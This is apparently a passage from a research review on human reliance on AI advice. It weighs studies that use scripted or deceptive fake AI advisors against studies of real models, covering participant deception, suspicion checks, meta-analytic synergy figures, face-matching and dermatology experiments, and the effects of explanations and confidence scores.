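The kind of AI people imagine also matters, at least for how they rate it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), participants planned a trip with a chatbot that was really a hired worker typing replies. Participants read that the bot was modelled on, for example, a toddler or a trained professional, and the workers didn't know which description a participant had read. People were more willing to keep using the bot if the description suggested low competence (4.25 against 3.42 on a five-point scale), apparently because it then exceeded their expectations. The wording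 of the conversations did not differ measurably.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that belief makes no difference. The effect varies in size and even in direction, so researchers can't easily correct for it afterwards and need participants to believe that an AI is advising them.

### How many people doubt the story?

Khadpe and colleagues checked indirectly whether participants believed they were advised by an AI, by asking how they thought the system worked technically. Two people read the answers independently and identified the same 13 participants, roughly one in ten, as suspecting that a human was involved. In a second study, they identified five of 120. A typo or a slow reply from the human worker had usually made these participants suspicious.

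Advice from a prepared file has no typos or delays unless the researchers add them, but a pattern in the advice can still look suspicious. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with 81 participants, the simulated AI contradicted people on half of the trials whatever they answered, which an observant participant might notice.

Cover stories can convince participants in a laboratory. In *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity* (2021), computer programs posed as two people in neighbouring rooms, and indirect questions suggested that every participant believed the story. All of them also believed that their pay depended on their performance, though everyone received 15 euros.

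These checks probably miss some doubters, so Khadpe and colleagues' one in ten is better read as a minimum. *Assessing the adequacy of postexperimental inquiries in deception* found that people are often unwilling to admit suspicion, and that offering a reward and asking by computer helped only modestly. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* found that people reported no more suspicion when researchers admitted to deceiving them before asking, which is evidence against the worry that asking about suspicion creates it.

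*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reports interviews with some of the people who heard the supposed AI in a moral-dilemma experiment with a hidden confederate. One called it a "soulless machine", another supposed that someone had uploaded moral norms into it, and others thought it needed more training. These comments suggest that they believed they had heard an AI. However, the interviewers asked about "the AI model", so anyone who doubted this would have had to contradict the question.

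The participants' answers also suggest that they believed an AI was advising them. Another group heard the same kind of unpopular answers from six confederates on a video call. In that group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from those they wrote down privately, compared with less than 3% in the groups with the AI. People with the AI apparently didn't feel that anyone was judging them.

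The remarks about training point to a different problem, that a participant can believe the cover story completely and still be responding to a much worse system than the one the researchers want to study. When the AI gave strange answers without reasons, some people concluded that it was a poor AI rather than that the researchers were tricking them.

### Do doubters behave differently?

A few participants who doubt that their advisor is an AI have little effect on an average. Suppose doubters follow wrong advice 30% of the time and the other participants follow it 50% of the time. Measured overreliance is then 48% if one participant in ten is a doubter, and 42% if four in ten are.

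The most relevant evidence on whether doubters behave differently comes from conformity studies, in which people hear others give a wrong answer and then give their own. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments* (2008), found 14 such studies that compared suspicious and unsuspicious participants. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten studies and about equally in four, and the effect was medium to large where it could be calculated. Taking advice is similar because people also decide whether to give up their own answer. Scripted studies may therefore slightly underestimate how much people rely on an AI they believe in.

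But the researchers mostly identified suspicion by interviewing people afterwards, so suspicion may not have caused the difference. Independent-minded people might be quicker both to doubt a story and to keep their own answer, and people who resisted the group may find it easier to say that they saw through the deception. If so, dropping doubters from the analysis, as Khadpe and colleagues did, removes some of the people least likely to follow any advisor and overstates reliance. Reporting results with and without the doubters is safer. *Moral echoes*, a study of responses to music, repeated its analysis without the 16 people who had guessed its purpose, and the results changed little.

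In a 2019 study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch, more than 600 people played games about sharing money, and suspicious players behaved like trusting ones, according to the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*. The study involved no deception, so the suspicious players were mistaken. Sharing money is also a weaker test of whether suspicion affects behavior than taking advice, because a person who doubts that an advisor is real has an obvious reason to ignore it.

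### The dispute over deception

Most experimental economists would reject a study with a fake AI, regardless of what its suspicion check found. Collins quotes a 2019 chapter in which Andreas Ortmann says that a social norm, not a law, effectively bans false statements to participants in laboratory economics. Economists give two practical reasons for avoiding such statements. People who suspect a lie change their behaviour, which defeats the purpose of the experiment. People who learn that one researcher lied to them may also distrust honest researchers who recruit from the same pool of participants.

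Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have no such ban. They generally accept deception if an ethics board approves it and the researchers explain it to participants afterwards (debriefing). Barrera and Simpson (2012), in *Much Ado About Deception*, observe that the two sides disagree mostly about practical consequences, not ethics. One side thinks deception makes results invalid, and the other thinks it does little harm and sometimes improves them.

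Hertwig and Ortmann describe two common justifications for deception. It lets researchers create situations that seldom arise naturally, and it catches people off guard when they might otherwise hide behaviour they are ashamed of. The first is the main justification for scripted advice, because researchers need the advice to be wrong often enough and on particular questions.

The strength of that justification depends on the alternatives to deception. According to *Bending Our Ethics Code* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Böhm, 2022), psychologists agree, at a minimum, that deception should be a last resort. Buçinca and colleagues could reasonably have called their simulated food recogniser a last resort in 2021, but that is harder to argue now that language models can make mistakes when instructed to.

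*Can I run studies that deceive participants?*, from the recruitment platform Prolific, allows researchers to misrepresent who or what a participant is dealing with, but only if they recruit people who have said they are comfortable with deceptive studies. Researchers must also debrief everyone, including people who drop out, and should let them withdraw their data. Participants can't see whether a particular study used the filter, but everyone it selects has already considered that a study might mislead them.

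Debriefing is harder online because people can leave before they reach the explanation, as *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* warns. This matters most when the advice could do harm later. *What's the Difference?* told participants that its recommendations about symptoms were preconfigured and were not medical advice. Someone who closed the page before reading this might have gone on believing the recommendations.

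### Does one lie spoil the next experiment?

*To deceive or not to deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008) tested the economists' argument directly. The researchers had 261 people at the University of California, Berkeley, play an investment game. About half were told their partner was human but played with a computer program, and they learned the truth before they left. A few weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to what looked like an unrelated study with real partners.

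| | Not deceived earlier | Deceived earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Came back | 58% | 51% |
| Women who came back | 66% | 43% |
| Men who came back | 48% | 65% |
| Average amount kept out of $20 | $14.58 | $14.92 |
| Betrayed their partner in a prisoner's dilemma | 65% | 68% |
| Made inconsistent choices between gambles | 3% | 14% |

Deceived people did not share or cooperate less, though Jamison and colleagues had expected them to because they would suspect they were playing a computer again. More of them chose inconsistently between gambles, perhaps because they took the study less seriously, but the difference was only nine people against two. The lower return rate among women is the firmest result. Since only 142 people came back, the study can't fully separate a change in behaviour from a change in who took part. A later experiment by Barrera and Simpson lost only 8% of its participants and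 found no differences in behaviour.

Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, studied more than 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They paid people according to the coin flips or die rolls they reported, which made it easy to cheat. Lying about the purpose of the study had no robust effect on cheating, even when the researchers made the lie absurd by claiming to study juggling clowns. People whom researchers had deceived before were more suspicious but no less honest. (Krasnow and colleagues found no link between past deception and suspicion.)

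None of these experiments tested whether people who have encountered one fake AI follow the next AI's advice less. Hertwig and Ortmann suggest that the effects of deception may carry over more between similar experiments. Experiments on AI advice are often similar, sharing a format and frequently recruiting from the same platforms. However, Rahwan and colleagues interpret the research on similar tasks as showing little effect.

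Only 11% of the participants in the second study said that no researcher had ever deceived them. If such deception does damage, the damage that economists want to prevent has largely happened on Mechanical Turk. One more fake AI may add little to it, but researchers who use a real AI there also can't assume that participants will believe it is real.

### Where deceiving begins

Both camps distinguish lying from leaving things out. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, for example, counts it as deception when a confederate poses as a participant, but as "incomplete disclosure" when researchers give people a quiz without mentioning that they are studying background noise.

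By this standard, the chatbot and the moral advisor are clear cases of deception. Khadpe and colleagues told participants they would interact with a bot, but connected them to one of five customer-service workers. They used people because no ordinary chatbot in 2020 was good enough for the results to remain relevant as AI improved. The researchers in the moral-dilemma experiment described an autonomous system that did not exist. They could have had a language model defend the same answers. An AI would then have written the advice, but it would still have been false to say that the AI had reached its answers independently.

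Logg and colleagues tried to avoid deception, and their case is harder to judge. For the weight estimates, they told participants that an algorithm had run calculations based on earlier participants' estimates. This was literally true, since the calculation was an average, and it told people where the numbers came from. In another experiment, participants read that an algorithm had estimated how attractive someone was from another person's perspective. This estimate was also an average of human guesses, but the researchers didn't tell participants that. Collins objects that he would have imagined software that analysed the written description.

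Hertwig and Ortmann note that people bring default assumptions to an experiment, and that researchers can mislead them by violating these without saying anything false. One could therefore define deception by whether participants feel misled once they know everything. Under that definition, the attractiveness wording looks worse than the weight wording, though only the participants could confirm this. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban* concludes that if economists ban lies because lies make people distrustful, they should also ban true statements that mislead.

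By the same reasoning, studies with real models can still deceive participants, though not about whether the AI exists. Most people probably assume that an assistant is meant to give correct answers, but Shaw and Nave's often was not, because it had secret instructions. People probably also assume that the errors they see are typical of the model, which is untrue when researchers curate the advice. A false accuracy figure, such as Rastogi and colleagues' 85%, can also mislead people about a real model.

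### What people now assume an AI is

One participant in Khadpe and colleagues' study, a programmer, confidently explained that the bot picked out words it knew and checked them against a database. He passed the suspicion check, and his guess was reasonable for a chatbot in 2020, but few people would describe a chatbot that way now. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), 97.5% of 304 American participants had at least basic experience of using language models in daily life, and 94.1% had at least moderate trust in AI.

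This probably makes some cover stories easier to believe and others harder. Almost any paragraph of advice could plausibly come from an AI. But if an AI misses the rice in a photograph of a meal, a participant who has shown such photographs to a chatbot may decide that the system is old, broken or fake. The same script could therefore produce less overreliance now than it did in 2021, even if people trust real AI systems more.

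The style of the advice also affects how participants see the advisor. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), some participants found the advice formulaic because it always cited three features, and one thought it followed an "artificial" pattern. The moral-dilemma experiment used a robotic voice to strengthen the impression of a machine. The voice may have done that, but it may also have suggested a rule-following computer more than a current assistant, which would fit the remarks about built-in norms and instructions. A suspicion check limited to whether participants believed the advisor was an AI would miss this difference. Researchers would learn more by asking participants to describe the system or name a product it resembles.

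### Telling participants the truth

The simplest way to avoid deceiving participants is to show them saved answers from a real model, as one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* did. The researchers could truthfully say that the answers came from an AI, but they could use only mistakes the model had made.

Researchers who need other mistakes could tell participants that they have selected or altered some of the advice. How much this would change behaviour probably depends on the wording. Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed eight studies in which participants knew something beforehand about the deception or the study's purpose. General warnings that an experiment might involve deception mostly had no effect, while specific information about the deception often did. A sentence such as "we may have changed some of the AI's answers for research purposes" might therefore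 have little effect on behaviour. Telling people that a quarter of the answers are wrong would probably make them check much more carefully than they would at work.

After even a vague disclosure, a participant who sees a strange recommendation may wonder whether the researchers planted it, instead of whether the AI is mistaken. That would make planted errors easier to reject and so lower measured overreliance.

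A technique from economics, proposed by Nicholas Bardsley in 2000 and mentioned by Jamison and colleagues, avoids some of this. Researchers tell participants that one of their tasks is real, that the rest are invented, and that only the real one affects their pay. In a study of AI advice, 23 of 24 questions could come with scripted advice and one with a live model's answer. Since participants don't know which is which, they do best by treating every recommendation as if it came from the model. To match an average incentive of 10 cents a question, the real question would have to pay $2.40. The method suits only studies without feedback, because participants would learn nothing about the real AI from a mistake in an invented task.

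Researchers could measure how much the cover story affects participants' reliance on the advice by randomly giving half of them the usual story and the other half a truthful account of where the advice came from, with the same recommendations for both. If the two groups relied on the advice about equally, researchers could drop the cover story in similar studies. Any difference between the groups would indicate how much the results depend on it.

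## Findings from scripted advisors compared with findings from real models

If scripted advice is a good substitute for a real model, experiments with either should get similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest comparison, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes.

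### The pooled comparison

Vaccaro and colleagues calculated two main outcomes, synergy and augmentation. Synergy is positive when people with the AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is positive when they do better than people alone. If people get 70% of questions right, the AI gets 80% and the pair gets 76%, augmentation is 6 percentage points and synergy is −4, because the pair scored below the AI alone. To combine results from different tasks, they converted each difference to Hedges' *g*, which divides it by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

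On average, augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23, so the AI usually helped people, but relying entirely on whichever of the two was better would have worked better still. Here are the results by type of AI, with 95% intervals. Shallow models are simpler ones, such as decision trees, and "Wizard of Oz" means scripted advice:

| Type of AI | Effect sizes | Synergy | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
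| Deep learning model | 198 | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.75) |
| Shallow model | 107 | −0.59 (−0.85 to −0.33) | 0.58 (0.42 to 0.75) |
| Wizard of Oz | 65 | −0.15 (−0.64 to 0.35) | 0.82 (0.56 to 1.09) |

Synergy differed significantly by type of AI (p = 0.026). The clearest contrast was between deep and shallow models, and the estimate for scripted advice fell between them. Scripted advice had the highest estimate for augmentation, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not report the type of AI as a significant factor there.

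The interval for synergy with scripted advice is about twice as wide as the other two. Judging by the published intervals, the true difference between deep models and scripts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 in favour of scripts to 0.7 in favour of deep models. That range includes zero, so the meta-analysis gives no sign that scripts distort synergy, but it can't rule out a distortion larger than most of the effects that researchers in this field study.

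### Who is better alone

Even a precise difference between experiments with scripted advisors and those with real models would not isolate the effect of scripting, because the experiments also differ in other ways, most importantly in whether the person or the AI does better alone. Synergy averaged 0.46 when people did better alone and −0.54 when the AI did.

Suppose people were better alone in a share *s* of a group's comparisons. If nothing else mattered, the group's average synergy would be

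0.46*s* − 0.54(1 − *s*) = *s* − 0.54.

A group would average −0.02, the figure for deep models, if people were better 52% of the time, and −0.15, the figure for scripts, if they were better 39% of the time. That difference of 13 percentage points would be enough to produce the whole gap.

Researchers who script an AI's advice set its accuracy, so they largely decide whether the AI or the participants will be better at the task. Buçinca and colleagues' simulated AI was far better at the meal task than people alone, so negative synergy was likely from the start, while Vasconcelos et al. set their AI's accuracy close to that of people. The estimate for scripted advice partly reflects such choices. Scripted advice showed lower synergy but higher augmentation than deep models, as we would expect if researchers tended to make their simulated AI better than the participants.

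Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study in which Cabrera, Perer and Hong used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

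Synergy also varied with the type of data, averaging 0.07 for tasks with images and −1.08 for tasks with numerical data, and deep models are especially common in image tasks. The three categories of AI do not include a separate one for curated or flipped advice, so researchers may have set the accuracy of some of the "real" models. The search ended in June 2023, so the results provide little evidence about current language models.

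### Matching faces with invented, altered and real advice

A direct test would randomly assign people to receive either scripted advice or a real model's own advice on the same questions. Nobody seems to have published one. Poelitz and colleagues came close with their puzzle experiment, but they kept the advice the same and compared doubts placed by the researchers with doubts based on the model's uncertainty.

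Research on face matching is the next best comparison, because different teams have used invented, altered and real advice for much the same task. Participants decide whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport officer does. They usually get 70–80% right when the faces are unfamiliar.

In an early experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, an invented algorithm labelled 60% of face pairs correctly and 20% incorrectly, and left the rest unresolved. People were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers how similar pairs of faces looked. Invented labels shifted their judgements, whether the labels supposedly came from a computer or a person.

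*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used a real neural network's answers but added mistakes. The network judged all 78 pairs of faces correctly. The researchers reversed its answer on six pairs whose similarity scores were close to the cut-off between "same" and "different". The 129 participants, who knew that the advice was 92.3% accurate, saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds. The advice improved their accuracy, most of all when they had little time. But wrong advice made them less accurate, and on average they were less accurate than the advice itself.

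Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, report the same pattern. In one dataset, 101 people improved their accuracy from 75.8% to 85.0% with advice that was 97.6% accurate. In a new experiment with 160 people and advice that was 95% accurate, people who trusted automation more improved more, and a few reached 100% accuracy.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used the unaltered output of a real system. Only 10% of their 160 face pairs showed different people, which is closer to the rate at a border than the usual 50%. They told participants that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. The system was right about every pair, so participants could have got a perfect score by copying its answers, but none of them got one.

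People therefore often reject correct advice in this task, even from a nearly perfect real system. The real system made no mistakes, so the evidence that people also follow wrong advice comes only from the experiments with invented or added mistakes. Researchers can hardly study overreliance on such a system without adding errors or finding much harder pairs.

Mueller and colleagues also object that invented advice with randomly scattered mistakes is unrealistic, because the same pairs tend to be difficult for people and networks. Hua and colleagues partly avoided this problem by reversing answers the network had nearly got wrong.

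### Two experiments with dermatologists

The results of two experiments on skin cancer differ more sharply. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 223 dermatologists scripted advice on whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, and the advice was right on 19 of them. With the advice, the dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.9%. Their relative AI reliance (RAIR), the rate at which they switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, was only 10%. Their relative self-reliance (RSR), the rate at which they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong, was 86%.

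*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, a report from 2020, describes a similar task with a real neural network. The dermatologists started with almost the same accuracy, 65.0%, and reached 73.6% with the network's help. The network alone scored 81.9%. Most of the dermatologists' improvement came from detecting more melanomas (74.6% of them, up from 59.4%).

One way to compare such results is to ask how much of the gap between people's own accuracy and the AI's accuracy they closed:

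| Experiment | Advice | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | scripted | 42% | 75% | 56% | 42% |
| Carragher and colleagues, faces | real network with added errors | 76% | 98% | 85% | 42% |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* | real network | 65% | 82% | 74% | 51% |
| Küper and colleagues, skin lesions | scripted | 64% | 79% | 65% | 7% |

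The meal figure is for advice given with a plain explanation. The results of the two scripted experiments differ more from each other than the scripted meal result does from either result based on a real network. The 7% figure is the exception, so whatever explains it can't apply to scripted advisors in general.

Küper and colleagues' participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and anything from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 after right advice that a lesion was malignant had clearly responded to the advice, but got no credit. A right answer could also become wrong just by moving into the middle range. This scoring may partly explain why participants lost 14% of their right answers to wrong advice while correcting only 10% of their wrong answers with right advice. Those figures alone suggest that participants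 were worse than chance at telling good advice from bad, but the weight of advice, which credits partial movement, was higher for right advice than for wrong.

Participants also had little basis for deciding when to follow the scripted AI. Küper and colleagues placed each recommendation randomly between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, so the AI looked about equally confident whether it was right or wrong. They randomly chose which five cases the AI would get wrong, regardless of difficulty. A real network's scores are often at least slightly informative, and its mistakes fall more often on ambiguous lesions, where they damage its reputation less. The experiments also used different participants and images, so these explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

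### Do people follow a real model's wrong advice?

The clearest rate for a current language model comes from *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026). In this experiment, 342 Chinese undergraduates answered 24 four-option questions about logic, data and the credibility of information. A third of them worked alone. The others answered first, discussed the question with a live version of ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) for up to three turns, and answered again. Half of this group also had to write down things such as the reason for their answer and what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation. Two people read the transcripts and recorded the last answer ChatGPT recommended.

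ChatGPT's recommendations were right 66.7% of the time, which is low for a 2026 model on short problems. Students without the reflection prompt accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, close to the 64% that Buçinca and colleagues found with scripted advice about meals. Making people stop and think reduced this rate in both experiments, to 39.7% with the reflection prompt and to 48% with cognitive forcing in the meal experiment.

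The effect on overall results was also small in both experiments. Students' final accuracy was 72.4% without the prompt and 75.1% with it. Given the spread of scores and 114 students per group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Ren's figures call for some caution because they are inconsistent. Ren reports that the final answers of students without the prompt matched ChatGPT's recommendation only 59% of the time. But ChatGPT was wrong on 33.7% of their questions, and the students accepted 62.4% of that wrong advice, so 21% of all their answers matched wrong advice. At most 12.7% of answers can have been right despite wrong advice, so at least 59.7% must have matched right advice. The overall match rate must therefore be at least 81%. One of the published figures must be wrong, and it may not be the 59%.

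Doctors are also more likely to make a mistake when a real model suggests it. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, analysed how 11 doctors, from general practitioners to specialists in liver imaging, diagnosed 150 ultrasound images with and without a model called BiTNet. The two sessions were four weeks apart, and about half of the doctors used the model first. BiTNet roughly tripled their odds of a correct diagnosis, but when its top suggestion was wrong, it multiplied their odds of giving that answer by 3.9 (95% interval 2.4 to 6.2). If doctors would have made the same mistake unaided on 10% of those images, this increase implies a rate of about 30% with the model.

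BiTNet probably made its mistakes on difficult images, where doctors would often have been wrong anyway. Studies of real models usually have this problem, but here the same doctors also read the same images without BiTNet, so the odds ratio measures the change that came with the advice. Researchers can thus get much of the control that a script offers by collecting unaided answers. However, the study had only 11 doctors, and they remembered from the first session that most of the images were normal.

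Experiments with scripted advisors and with real models therefore both show that wrong advice misleads many people. They don't establish a common rate, and the similarity between 62% and 64% is partly coincidence. Both rates depend on how often people would have made the same mistake unaided. Participants in the meal experiment could also check the advice by looking at the plate, whereas ChatGPT's mistakes were usually plausible errors of reasoning, such as generalising too far from a graph.

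### Do people tell good advice from bad?

Experiments with scripted advisors often suggest that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong. When the messages were neutral, Mizrak and colleagues' participants switched to right advice only slightly more often than to wrong advice, and people agreed with the fictional model Theta more when it was wrong than when it was right. Results with real models vary more, and some are considerably better.

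In Ren's study, for example, if the accuracy figures are correct, students without the reflection prompt accepted at least 90% of ChatGPT's right answers and 62.4% of its wrong ones. Part of this gap would exist even if they had ignored ChatGPT, because they would have got many of the same questions right. But they scored 72.4% overall, compared with 65.8% for students working alone and 66.3% for ChatGPT in their group, so they must have had some success in choosing between their own answers and ChatGPT's.

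*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that people and AI agents together did better in trivia tournaments than either did alone. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players chose their AI teammates from 16 agents that other people had built with models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now well behind the best ones, and the agents' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer, which produced 1,440 decisions in total.

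Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a right suggestion (underreliance) 3.9% of the time and gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time. Both figures seem to be shares of all decisions, not of the trials with right or wrong advice, which may explain why they are so much lower than Ren's 62.4%. When one of the two agents agreed with a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%. If 3.9% were a share of only the trials with right advice, such agreement could have occurred in at most about 6% of them.

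Most experiments with scripted advisors can't show that 64.5% effect, because they provide only one advisor. When two real models disagree, people may listen to the one that confirms what they already think. Strong teams were particularly susceptible to this.

The players had several advantages over the typical participant in a scripted study. They knew the subject well, discussed their answers with teammates, cared about winning, and learned how good each agent was over many rounds. Their error rate fell from 28% to 18% as they played. The question writers also looked for questions on which people and AI had different strengths. This raises the best possible joint score, so the synergy depends partly on the researchers' choices, even though every AI answer came from a real model.

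Participants in Tejeda and colleagues' study were similarly good at choosing when to follow a real classifier. They also got feedback and knew what everyday objects look like. Raees and Papangelis warn that crowd workers may not rely on an AI for complex tasks in the same way its intended users would. But expertise alone doesn't ensure that people benefit from advice, since Küper and colleagues' dermatologists had an average of more than 15 years' experience and still gained almost nothing from their scripted advisor.

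Evidence from actual work is rarer. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child maltreatment hotline who decide which reports to investigate. A tool showed them a score for the risk to the child, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. This let the researchers compare staff's responses to correct and incorrect scores without inventing any errors. Staff took the tool into account, since their decisions changed after it arrived, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In an extended version from 2022, Fogliato and colleagues call overrides of wrong scores "corrective overrides".

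This seems to conflict with the scripted experiments, in which people can hardly tell right advice from wrong. A likely reason is that hotline staff can learn things the score leaves out, by listening to the caller and looking up other information, while participants in a typical experiment see only the profile or picture that the AI supposedly judged. The errors also came from a software fault, which might produce scores that clash with the facts of a case more obviously than a model's ordinary mistakes do. Because the faulty scores were not assigned at random, the affected cases may have differed in other ways. The study is good evidence that experienced staff can catch some errors, but it can't reliably predict how many they would catch with another system.

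Real advice can also be inconclusive, unlike the advice in most scripts. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Most scripts give a definite recommendation on every trial, so experiments that use them can measure whether people accept a recommendation but not how often they would ignore an inconclusive score.

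People may also decide how much to rely on advice before they consider its content. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised February 2026), students in Osaka estimated how much of a news article a person had written and how much GPT-2, an old language model, had generated. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4, another student or, in an additional experiment, a linguistics expert, and could revise their own. They moved further towards GPT-4's estimates than towards other students'. They also relied more on sources they trusted. Their accuracy improved mainly when they relied on good advice, and GPT-4's advice was better than other students'.

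Students were more likely to use advice at all when it was further from their first estimate, but they moved a smaller share of the way towards it. An average weight of advice would hide this, because the first effect raises the average and the second lowers it.

Howard and colleagues' participants, by contrast, responded to invented labels in the same way whether the labels were said to come from a person or a computer. The results may differ because the tasks did. But GPT-4 and the students also gave different estimates, so people may have preferred GPT-4 partly for what it recommended. Howard and colleagues used scripted advice, so they could change the supposed source while keeping everything else the same.

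Fu and Hanaki's students could become more accurate by following advice more, but a script can also remove that benefit. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. The guidance they received, said to come from either people or an AI, was right only half of the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers. The design can therefore show whether people follow advice that cannot be expected to make them more accurate.

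### Do explanations help?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect. Synergy averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, and augmentation averaged 0.62 with them and 0.65 without. These averages combine real and scripted explanations, including some that people can check and some they can't, so they are compatible with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos et al., in which a highlighted path reduced overreliance only when it saved people enough work.

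Real models sometimes produce explanations that people can check. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Players had just heard the question, so they could easily check whether the clues fitted the suggested answer. This supports Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify the advice. The evidence is weaker than that from the maze experiments, because the researchers did not randomize which explanations cited clues. Better agents may have cited more of them, or the clues may have been more obvious in easier questions.

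The tournaments also show why real explanations often fail. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were signs that an agent was right, but players were more likely to trust explanations that superficially resembled the question or contained quotations. This mismatch disappears if a researcher writes an explanation whose most noticeable feature is also the best sign of an error, such as a path through a wall. Experiments with such explanations will show a larger benefit than players could get from the tournament agents.

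More detailed advice can also change how often people follow it without making them more discerning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with advice that was correct 75% of the time, in which some participants saw the advice broken down by the type of input it was based on. The conditions differed in how often people followed the advice, but little in how well people told correct advice from incorrect advice. Where people accepted 10 percentage points more of the correct advice, they rejected 8.8 points less of the incorrect advice. That drop would have been 10 points if they had agreed more with all advice, correct or not.

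Agreeing more often still led to more correct answers when the advice was right 75% of the time. Accepting correct advice 10 percentage points more often adds 7.5 correct answers per 100 questions (0.75 × 10), while rejecting wrong advice 8.8 points less often loses 2.2 (0.25 × 8.8). People would have had to reject wrong advice 30 points less often to cancel the gain. A study that reported only overreliance would make this change look harmful.

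Studies of confidence scores conflict more clearly, and much of the conflict comes from differences in the quality of the scores. When players and agents disagreed in the trivia tournaments, the agents' confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. Li and Steyvers' scripted scores helped people most when the scores separated right from wrong advice almost perfectly. Trivia players could not have gained nearly as much from their agents' scores, however sensibly they used them.

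Wiratchawa and colleagues found that doctors had about 2.9 times the odds of giving BiTNet's answer when its confidence was above 50%. This resembles the effect of Fregosi and colleagues' scripted labels, but the doctors' response to the confidence scores may not explain the whole difference. BiTNet was probably more confident on clear images, where doctors would often have reached the same diagnosis without it, and this part of the ultrasound analysis used only the session with the model. Researchers could test how much the scores influenced doctors by comparing the same doctors' unaided answers on those images, or by showing different confidence scores for the same diagnosis.
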